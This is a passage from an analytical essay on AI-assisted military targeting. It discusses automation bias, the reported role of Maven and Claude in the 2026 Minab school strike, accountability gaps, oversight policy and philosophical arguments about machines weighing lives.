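| State liability | The state's forces broke the laws of war, whether or not any individual is guilty | The government, which owes reparation |
| Duty to explain | The strike harmed civilians | The government and the armed forces |

Command responsibility does not fill the gap, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. If the people who programmed and operated the weapon committed no crime, their commander cannot be guilty of failing to stop them. A state can be liable even if no individual is guilty, but an honest and reasonable mistake may not break any rule. The duty to explain is partly legal and partly political. Heller's comparison between machines and soldiers is weakest here, because a soldier who mistook an ambulance for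 a tank can tell an investigator what he thought he saw.

### Approving without judging

Sparrow was writing about weapons that attack without approval. When a decision-support system recommends a target, an officer still has to approve the strike, so someone should always be answerable for it. But it is hardly fair to put all the blame on an officer who had no real chance to judge the recommendation.

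*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a computer's answer and overlook evidence against it. The research that Heller reviews found it in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Warning people that the computer might be wrong did not prevent the bias.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School measured something similar in people using an AI assistant. Gupta (2026) reports in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article in Stanford's student newspaper, that people followed the assistant about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong. They also became more confident in their answers, even after it had misled them. A 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow a faulty answer. If the odds started at three to one, people would then follow nine wrong answers out of ten. These were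 ordinary users with no lives at stake. Trained officers might take more care, but the research on experts gives little reason to expect it.

People can also trust a computer too little. Heller cites the American destroyer John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017 after its captain refused to rely on a new navigation system that had proved unreliable. He also cites the crew of the Vincennes, who disregarded their ship's combat system. Telling officers to be more sceptical would therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

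As software improves, people check it less. Suppose one program is wrong about 100 of 1,000 targets, and wary reviewers catch 90 of the mistakes, so 10 get through. A better program is wrong about only 10, but the reviewers have learned to trust it and catch only 2, so 8 get through. The better program is still preferable because fewer wrong targets are bombed. But human review stopped 90 per cent of the first program's mistakes and only 20 per cent of the second's, so the army can no longer present review as the main protection against error.

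The number of recommendations also affects how long people can spend reviewing each one. War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision, but that is true only if one person makes all the decisions one after another. Fifty people working in parallel around the clock would have 72 minutes for each. To judge whether review was serious, we would need to know how many reviewers there were and what they could look up, as well as the number of strikes.

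Officers may feel less responsible for a strike if they feel that the computer decided on it. The Conversation's *Human oversight of AI systems may not be as effective* describes a 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, who argued that people working with computers can come to see themselves as not accountable for the results. If they were right, an army could keep a person formally responsible for every strike while weakening that person's reasons to be careful.

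### What Maven and Claude did in Iran

The United States used AI more in its 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. Its main AI tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to attack, including which munitions to use.

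Officers previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Michael Kurilla, a retired general who helped to build the new process, said it allowed American forces to attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, according to Lyngaas's CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

Accounts differ on the role of Anthropic's model Claude. Lyngaas's sources said that AI tools such as Claude sifted through data and flagged potential targets for commanders. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer, says that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The difference may be mostly wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it. In both accounts, AI supports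 the decision and a person approves the attack.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from more than 150 to 182. The Public's Radio's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* gives 165 or more, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives 175 or more. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that 123 children died, 45 fewer than Iranian state media counted.

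The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as military. Satellite images showed the change. The Washington Post (2026) found that the site had gained separate entrances by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible by 2017. An American intelligence analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019. But The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that the analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

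The planners then had little time to find the mistake. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to settle the target list. They also mentioned cuts to the staff who worked to protect civilians. In 2018 Congress had required the Pentagon to set up a centre for this work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the Trump administration had tried to close the centre but needed Congress to change the law.

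In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. But in September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had relied too heavily on AI. These staff had expected Maven in particular to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

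An official inquiry has linked AI to the error, but nobody has shown that a program chose the school. The inquiry's findings have not been released, so the public knows of them only from officials' descriptions. Those officials said people trusted the software to do a check that it did not do, which is automation bias.

Three sources told CNN that, before the strike, the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored the prompts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. This is consistent with the account of too much trust. A reminder that a record is old may appear so often that people stop reading it, and it does not show that children now use the building.

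None of these accounts lists anger as a cause. If a machine with no emotions had approved the target from the same record, it would have made the same mistake.

In the same war, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when the mistake was discovered. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls this an apparent textbook case of automation bias, but acknowledges that the public does not know how the analyst used AI or how the error was found. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad analysts had always failed to question their sources, but that AI made it easier to be confident without knowing where the information came from.

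### Who has answered for Minab?

Planners who honestly believed the school was a naval base have the same defence to a criminal charge as Heller's soldier with the ambulance. A prosecutor would have a better case against someone who knew the record might be wrong and pushed the target through anyway, because that comes close to recklessness. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output based on it.

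The case against the United States as a state does not depend on finding that person. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. In a non-binding report, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in the town of Lamerd, where another strike killed 22 people.

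The government has done worst on the duty to explain. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. More than 120 days later, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted the blame nor released its findings. Investigators had submitted them to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the number of possible missteps, some of them years old, had caused the delay. The findings were still secret in late September. The government could have published the history of a database entry without understanding how any language model works, so the opacity of AI does not explain its silence.

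### "Humans make decisions"

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. As far as anyone outside the Pentagon knows, that is true of Minab, but it does not answer the objection that the people who approved the strike had not noticed the target was a school. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, and one said that having an approval button does not demonstrate control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

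The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The current version, from 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It also governs weapons, while Maven is software for planning and choosing targets. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

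The Pentagon has broader guidelines for responsible AI, but it does not always follow them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results:

- Six officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
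- Four said that the project's requirements did not match the guidelines.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after its release.

Ten projects are too few to support conclusions about the rest, and some were at an early stage. But the division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the others.

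### The limits Anthropic wanted

Anthropic tried to rule out by contract the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 the Pentagon rejected the company's proposed safeguards, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. A legal battle followed, and Hegseth called Anthropic's chief executive an "ideological lunatic". Pentagon users resisted replacing Claude and estimated that certifying a substitute could take 12 to 18 months.

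The Pentagon reasonably argues that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations its forces carry out. But a promise to obey the law is a weak safeguard, because the law holds commanders responsible for their strikes without explicitly limiting where they may use AI to choose targets. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have covered the strike on Minab anyway, because Claude and Maven were supporting people who made the formal decision, and the company was willing to allow that.

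### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The forum works by consensus, so a few objectors can block an agreement. In 2022 seventy states, including the United States and Britain, issued a joint statement on the subject, though they disagreed about what human control should require. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that 130 governments had declared support for a binding agreement by April 2026. In December 2026 no treaty on autonomous weapons was yet in force.

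A treaty limited to weapons that attack without further human action would not cover Maven. Campaigners have begun to address this gap. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) discusses Israel's automated tools in Gaza as well as autonomous weapons.

### Control, certification, records and compensation

*Meaningful human control* is a proposed standard that requires a person to understand each use of force and be able to stop it. One influential version comes from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on autonomous weapons. It requires the person to be fully aware of the situation in the target area, to have enough time to consider the target and whether the attack is necessary and proportionate, and to be able to call off the attack quickly.

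If someone at Central Command had met the first condition, the school would probably have survived. Heller doubts that people can meet such conditions in combat. The controller would have the same biases as a soldier, plus automation bias, and nobody could follow a swarm of weapons that choose their targets together. He prefers what the engineer Missy Cummings calls *meaningful human certification*. Before a battle, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and establish that the weapon could attack it at least as well as soldiers could. They would do this calmly, with time to check their work and argue about it.

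Certification would give investigators a signature to start from, and it suits a weapon with a narrow job, such as attacking tanks in open desert. But Minab fits poorly with Heller's view that people decide better before the fighting starts. The false entry was in the database through years of peace, and the analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 was not under fire. A certificate for Maven would have helped only if the testers had checked how it handled outdated records, and somebody would still have had to correct them.

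An army could also test whether its reviewers are exercising control. In training, it could add targets it knows to be wrong, such as a school listed as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they approved three-quarters of them, like the people in the Wharton experiment, the army would know that its approval step was mostly a formality. War on the Rocks suggests also using AI to challenge each recommendation, and since Minab, Palantir has built tools that recheck the underlying intelligence. These could catch errors that tired people miss, but reviewers may come to trust the second program as uncritically as the first.

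*Audit records* preserve what the software showed, which sources it used and how old they were, and what the reviewer did. According to Hehir, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether anyone had used AI in the 2024 American air strikes in Iraq that reportedly killed civilians. Without that information, no one can assign blame or learn from the mistake. After the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, by contrast, reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the US National Archives already tells agencies to keep AI results they rely on in making decisions. Records would also help prosecutors prove the knowledge or recklessness that Heller's argument depends on. But they are of little use to the public if the government keeps them secret, as it has kept the Minab findings.

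A government could compensate families whenever its forces killed civilians by mistake, without anyone having to prove a crime. It could do so whatever mixture of people and software had caused the mistake, and the payments would give it a financial reason to prevent others. Suppose it had to pay $1 million for each death, and an analyst needed ten hours, at $100 an hour, to recheck one target. Rechecking a campaign's 1,000 targets would cost $1 million, while a mistake that killed 150 people would cost $150 million. The checks would pay for themselves if they prevented one such mistake in every 150 campaigns, and a hundred analysts could finish a campaign's checks in less than three weeks. A rich government might still treat the payments as a cost of fighting quickly, and it could pay every family without telling them what had gone wrong.

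## Is it wrong for a machine to weigh lives even if it weighs them well?

Some people would object to giving a machine any say in who dies even if the army kept complete records of every strike, compensated every bereaved family and made fewer errors. Several philosophers and lawyers think, for different reasons, that it would be wrong to let a program choose whom to kill even if it mistook fewer civilians for fighters than soldiers do and predicted the harm from each strike more accurately.

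### Deciding and choosing

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding, according to Just Tech's summary of the same title, is a computation that someone can eventually program. Choosing is the product of judgement, which can include factors that can't be expressed as numbers, such as emotions. In the bridge example, working out which bomb causes fewer deaths per day of delay is deciding, while settling how many days of delay a life is worth is choosing.

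Weizenbaum allowed that computers might reach correct decisions in law or psychiatry, but objected that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The philosopher James Moor quotes this to dispute it. According to *What computers shouldn’t do*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, Weizenbaum also wanted to keep computers away from battlefield planning, partly because nobody can fully understand a large program.

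His complaint was about people as well as machines. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* outlines his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think their moral objection would be enough, so they gave the government a technical argument for using landmines widely instead. The story closely resembles the origins of McNamara's barrier in Laos, which combined mines with sensors and air strikes.

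Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that computers can decide in the full sense of the word. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the possible positions and learned from many games which features of a position mattered. It eventually beat a champion. Moor also denied that a computer must share human experience to be competent. For example, it may be very good at choosing a treatment for a bacterial infection even though it never has one.

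Moor then asked how anyone would know that a computer decides well. A horse either wins or loses, so betting on horses has a clear standard, and a long record of picking winners is enough proof. Grading students has what he called a fuzzy standard, so a grader has to justify the grades. Recognising a tank is like betting on horses, while judging whether six deaths are excessive is more like grading.

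Moor was willing to let computers make a very wide range of decisions, but he thought they should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. The exchange rate *w* is such a priority, so he and Weizenbaum would both have left it to people.

### What the critics think is missing

Christof Heyns, the United Nations investigator who conceded that robots would not act out of revenge, argued in a later book chapter that accuracy would not be enough. Heller quotes the central passage, which comes to this:

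1. A decision to kill is so grave that a human being must make it afresh each time.
2. When an autonomous weapon attacks, no human being has made that decision about this target.
3. The attack is therefore wrong, even if the weapon is more accurate than a person.

Heyns saw this as a matter of dignity. He wrote that a machine that decides whether to use force against someone may treat that person as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting".

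Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, begins with an idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at him as a person. Sparrow builds on this:

1. Someone who kills in war must treat the target as a person, which includes considering whether he has a right not to be attacked.
2. When a weapon selects the target, nobody stands in that relation to him.
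3. The attack therefore disrespects him, however reliable the weapon is.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser look at the killer's motives instead:

1. Anyone who kills in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which machines lack.
3. A machine therefore cannot kill for the right reasons, even if it kills exactly the people whom a good soldier would have killed.

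Purves and his colleagues describe a soldier who hates an ethnic group and joins the army to kill its members, but attacks only lawful targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to fight, even though the same enemies would die. Purves and his colleagues argue that if a soldier's bad motives matter, it should also matter that a machine kills without any motives.

The legal scholar Kalpouzos (2020) makes a different argument in *Double Elevation*, that applying the law of war properly takes "situated judgement" by a person who brings emotion and imagination to the particular case. He thinks armies have long used technology to rise above their enemies, out of reach, and above themselves, away from human failings such as panic and anger. Favoring machines because they lack anger and revenge is a clear example of the second aim. Kalpouzos accuses lawyers of helping armies pursue these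 aims when they treat the law of war as a set of rules that a program could apply.

Kalpouzos has a point about proportionality, because a program can apply the word "excessive" only after somebody has turned it into a number or examples. Macintosh hopes that robots could become "unbiased engines of legal purpose", free of the partiality and weak will of the people who now enforce the law. But where the law leaves its purpose open, somebody has to settle that purpose before a robot can serve it. Kalpouzos's argument is weaker for the rule of distinction. Recognising an enemy uniform depends more on good eyesight than on imagination, and Heller points out that a soldier in uniform is generally a lawful target whatever he is thinking.

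### Artillery, mines and the soldier who does not think

People should not use these objections to condemn autonomous weapons for something they accept in other weapons. The table applies three of these objections to older ways of killing.

| Way of killing | Did someone decide afresh? (Heyns) | Did someone treat the target as a person? (Sparrow) | Did someone have the right reasons? (Purves and colleagues) |
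|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range artillery fires at an area | Yes about the barrage, no about each person under it | Barely, since the gunners may never learn who was there | Possibly |
| A mine explodes under a passer-by | Only when a soldier laid it, perhaps months earlier | Barely, since it could have been anyone | Possibly, when the soldier laid it |
| A soldier fires without reflecting | Hardly | No, though he could have | No |

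Heller's main reply to the critics is that their standards, applied strictly, condemn much of ordinary war. Standards loose enough to permit artillery may also permit an autonomous weapon, because an officer decides to launch that too. His many examples include the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, which seeks out any submarine within range when a helicopter drops it, and barrage fire, in which soldiers fill an area with shells without aiming at anyone in particular.

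Heller says that states have used such weapons for decades without significant ethical objection. That is true of torpedoes, but most states have joined a 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, largely because a mine can't tell a soldier from a farmer and goes on killing after the soldiers have left. Sparrow observes that comparing autonomous weapons with mines may make people more uncomfortable with both. In *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), a rejoinder to Jenkins and Purves, he also describes the other side's strongest example, a marked and fenced minefield that protects a fixed installation.

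Artillery differs from an autonomous weapon in degree. An officer who orders a ten-minute barrage on a hillside knows where and when people may die and can look for civilians first, while one who releases a weapon to search a city for a week doesn't know where or when. The ICRC makes roughly this objection to autonomous weapons, that the user does not know which target the weapon will attack, where or when. An army could therefore meet part of Heyns's objection by limiting how far and how long a weapon may search.

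Soldiers who kill without reflection are a harder problem for the critics. Heller doubts that people in a firefight have time to contemplate the value of a life, and he quotes a serviceman who said that killing people was "like squashing an ant". Heyns could consistently answer that this soldier also does wrong, because he failed to think when he could have, but then having a human being present is not enough. An officer who spends twenty seconds approving a name from a computer's list has not made a new decision in any sense that Heyns could have cared about.

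Sparrow tests his own argument in the same way. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates is unlikely to know who will die. He concedes that if she can still respect her targets, perhaps an officer who launches a robot can too, because the robot may be only the tool with which she kills. Sparrow then relies on convention instead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because people everywhere understand it as contempt. He argues that using killer robots also expresses contempt, since surveys show widespread hostility to them. He admits that this makes the case weaker than critics of these weapons might like, but he thinks it still justifies a ban.

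An argument from convention against autonomous weapons loses its force if people get used to them. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, also find it unconvincing because weapons that people regard as evil in themselves, such as poison gas, cause gratuitous suffering, which a robot's bullet need not cause. They propose instead that soldiers have an unspoken contract in which each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to other agents who can understand the value of a life. An army therefore cannot hand its part in the contract to a robot.

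This explains why soldiers might feel cheated by a robot even if it obeys every law. But it is unclear that they would insist on such terms if asked. A soldier who wanted to survive after surrendering might prefer an enemy that never shoots prisoners, however little it understands. The contract also covers only soldiers, while the strongest worries about machines concern civilians, who never agreed to give anything up.

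Skerker and colleagues acknowledge that the argument about right reasons has an awkward consequence, since a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses this to defend the weapons. Real soldiers will probably act for the right reasons but may not, so the article argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong ones is morally preferable. Revenge is a clear example of a wrong reason, so anyone who thinks motives matter has to admit that the emotion argument is partly right, although a machine's user may still launch it out of revenge.

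### Did anyone choose the rule?

Heller's more basic reply is that the machine only carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so it does not decide at all. Under a simple rule, the weapon might fire if the camera image matches a stored image with a probability above 95 per cent, and otherwise keep searching. Whoever wrote and activated that rule decided to kill the people who fit it. Heller argues that saying the weapon decided treats it as human, which is the mistake the critics warn against.

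Moor had already answered a version of this by distinguishing the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Citizens use a president to make certain decisions, and the president still makes them. In the same way, people can use a computer to make decisions, and the computer still makes them. Moor feared that people who denied this would underestimate how much control they were handing over.

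Heller's argument is more convincing for the 95 per cent rule. A person can read the rule, predict roughly what it will do and be ashamed of it. That is much harder with a system that has learned its rules from examples. Suppose engineers train a program on 100,000 drone images that analysts have labelled "fighter" or "civilian", and the program learns that men who gather around pickup trucks are usually fighters. The engineers chose the images and the threshold, but nobody decided that standing near a truck was a reason to kill someone. The engineers might have objected if anybody had proposed it.

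Part of this problem already appears in Heller's sources. According to one, a machine acts in accordance with its programming whether or not anyone could have foreseen its behaviour. That is a good reason to hold the people who launched it responsible, but the claim that they chose the rule is harder to defend, since they chose only a procedure for finding one. The claim is harder still to defend for language models, because when the same model recommends a nuclear strike in one run and advises against it in the next, it is hard to say which answer its makers chose.

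A defender of Heller could rightly reply that nobody writes down how a recruit learns to recognise a fighter either, but the recruit can notice that he is about to shoot a man for standing near a truck and ask himself whether that is reason enough. Heyns wanted somebody to ask that question about each target. Perhaps nobody has asked it at all when a machine learns its rule, whereas someone who writes a rule may at least have asked it about the whole class of targets.

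Machine learning also weakens one of the critics' arguments. Purves and his colleagues hold that moral judgement can't be reduced to a list of principles, and that a computer needs such a list. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) objects that a machine could infer its principles from a large set of cases without a programmer spelling them out. That objection looks stronger now, because language models handle many moral questions that nobody wrote rules for. So a learned system may imitate human judgement better than a written rule does, but it may also leave less of the judgement to anyone who could defend it.

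### What human judgement would cost

If machines made fewer mistakes, insisting on human judgement would kill more people by mistake. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a hypothetical soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a machine that has no moral understanding but picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would pick 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. Anyone who insists on the soldier has to explain why his moral understanding justifies attacking 150 more wrong targets.

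One of Sparrow's two answers is that the standard for sparing civilians should be perfection. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't excuse himself by saying that others kill three. Sparrow is right about that, but a government choosing between two imperfect forces isn't excusing either of them, and choosing the one that kills three civilians instead of two would take it further from perfection.

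Some writers say that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drones to the Pakistani army, which was more destructive, and that people under threat might prefer autonomous weapons too. Sparrow's other answer is that such a preference is coerced, because the army is telling civilians to accept one danger or face a worse one. The coercion undermines any claim that the civilians have agreed to the war. But it does not make the worse danger less bad for them, and it would be strange to give them the option they fear more because their choice was not free.

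The argument does not depend on adding up lives. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) instead defend the weapons within just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how war can be right. Someone who cares only about individual rights might reason similarly. If each person in a town is less likely to be wrongly killed when the army sends machines, then each has a reason to want the machines, and nobody has to sacrifice one person for the sake of many.

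Purves, Jenkins and Strawser largely accept this. In a passage that Heller quotes, they say that cutting civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 "might very well override" their objection. This concession is sensible, but it makes their objection another thing to weigh against lives. If human judgement is worth less than 9,000 lives, someone has to decide whether it is worth 900, or nine. People who think that machines should not make such trade-offs must presumably make this one themselves.

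Heller quotes several other critics who say that no improvement in accuracy could make these weapons acceptable. He admits that he can't refute them, because people either accept their starting point or reject it. This is true, and it is also true of his own starting point.

### Twenty hours into a firefight

Ray Ramos, a former platoon leader in the US Army Rangers, had as much reason as anyone to want a machine to take over. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, having climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay published in October by the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) recalls that radio intercepts showed the enemy closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. One Ranger was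 shot and wounded, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

He thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he thinks it would be a mistake to let a machine decide in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes, much as Weizenbaum did fifty years earlier.

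His story supports Heller at least as well as it supports him. An exhausted officer under fire trusted reports that all agreed but were wrong. A machine with the same reports might have made the same mistake, but it would not have been tired. Ramos's example of the child is also a prediction that machines will judge badly, and a good enough machine would prove it false.

Such a machine would not undermine the part of Ramos's account about what he did afterwards. He had made a judgement about particular people in a particular place, and he could say so to his commander and to the men who were hurt. An officer who had released a machine onto the ridge could have accepted responsibility for releasing it, but could not have explained why it fired at that location. Heller and his critics disagree about whether that difference is worth additional casualties, and Ramos's experience can't settle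 the question.

### Estimating harm, approving a strike, choosing war

None of these arguments is a reason to keep machines from estimating harm. Heyns, Sparrow and Purves all object to killing that no person has properly decided on, but an estimate leads to a killing only if a person acts on it. If a program predicts deaths in the houses near the bridge more accurately than an officer does, ignoring it out of respect for human judgement shows very little respect for the families who live there.

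Approving a strike is harder, but an army could partly avoid choosing between human judgement and saving lives by requiring both a person's approval and the program's agreement. Critics who object to a machine authorising a killing have no reason to object to one preventing it, because nobody has to decide afresh in order to spare someone. Suppose officers choose 1,000 targets, of which 200 are wrong, and the program independently rejects 95 per cent of the wrong ones. Ten wrong attacks remain, compared with 50 if the machine had chosen alone. If the program also rejects 5 per cent of the 800 correct targets, the army loses 40 lawful attacks.

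That calculation overstates the benefit if the officer and the program make the same mistakes, for example because both rely on an outdated record that lists a school as a barracks. Officers might also grow careless because they expect the program to catch their errors. And an army fighting for its survival may not be able to accept the delay or the loss of 40 attacks. In that case, following Heyns's principle would lead to more deaths, including among the army's own soldiers and the people they defend. For most planned strikes, though, a machine with a veto would save more civilians than either the officer or the machine alone, and a person would still decide on each killing.

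The decision to go to war is the least suitable for a machine, and Moor's distinction between ability and power helps to explain why. Many people may have the ability to make a president's decisions, but only the president has the power, which comes from an election. A program that forecast wars accurately would have the ability without the power. Voters could delegate the power to it, as Moor thought they could for other decisions. But he thought people should never hand over one task, setting priorities among basic values, and they would be doing so if they let a program decide whether independence, territory or an ally's safety is worth thousands of deaths.

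Moor also wanted people to ask how any computer had demonstrated its competence. Engineers can answer with thousands of tests if the computer recognises tanks, but nobody could answer for one that chooses wars, because wars are rare and unlike one another. The assumption that the machine weighs lives well is easiest to grant when it estimates blast damage, but it is hard to say what would make the assumption true when it decides whether to go to war.
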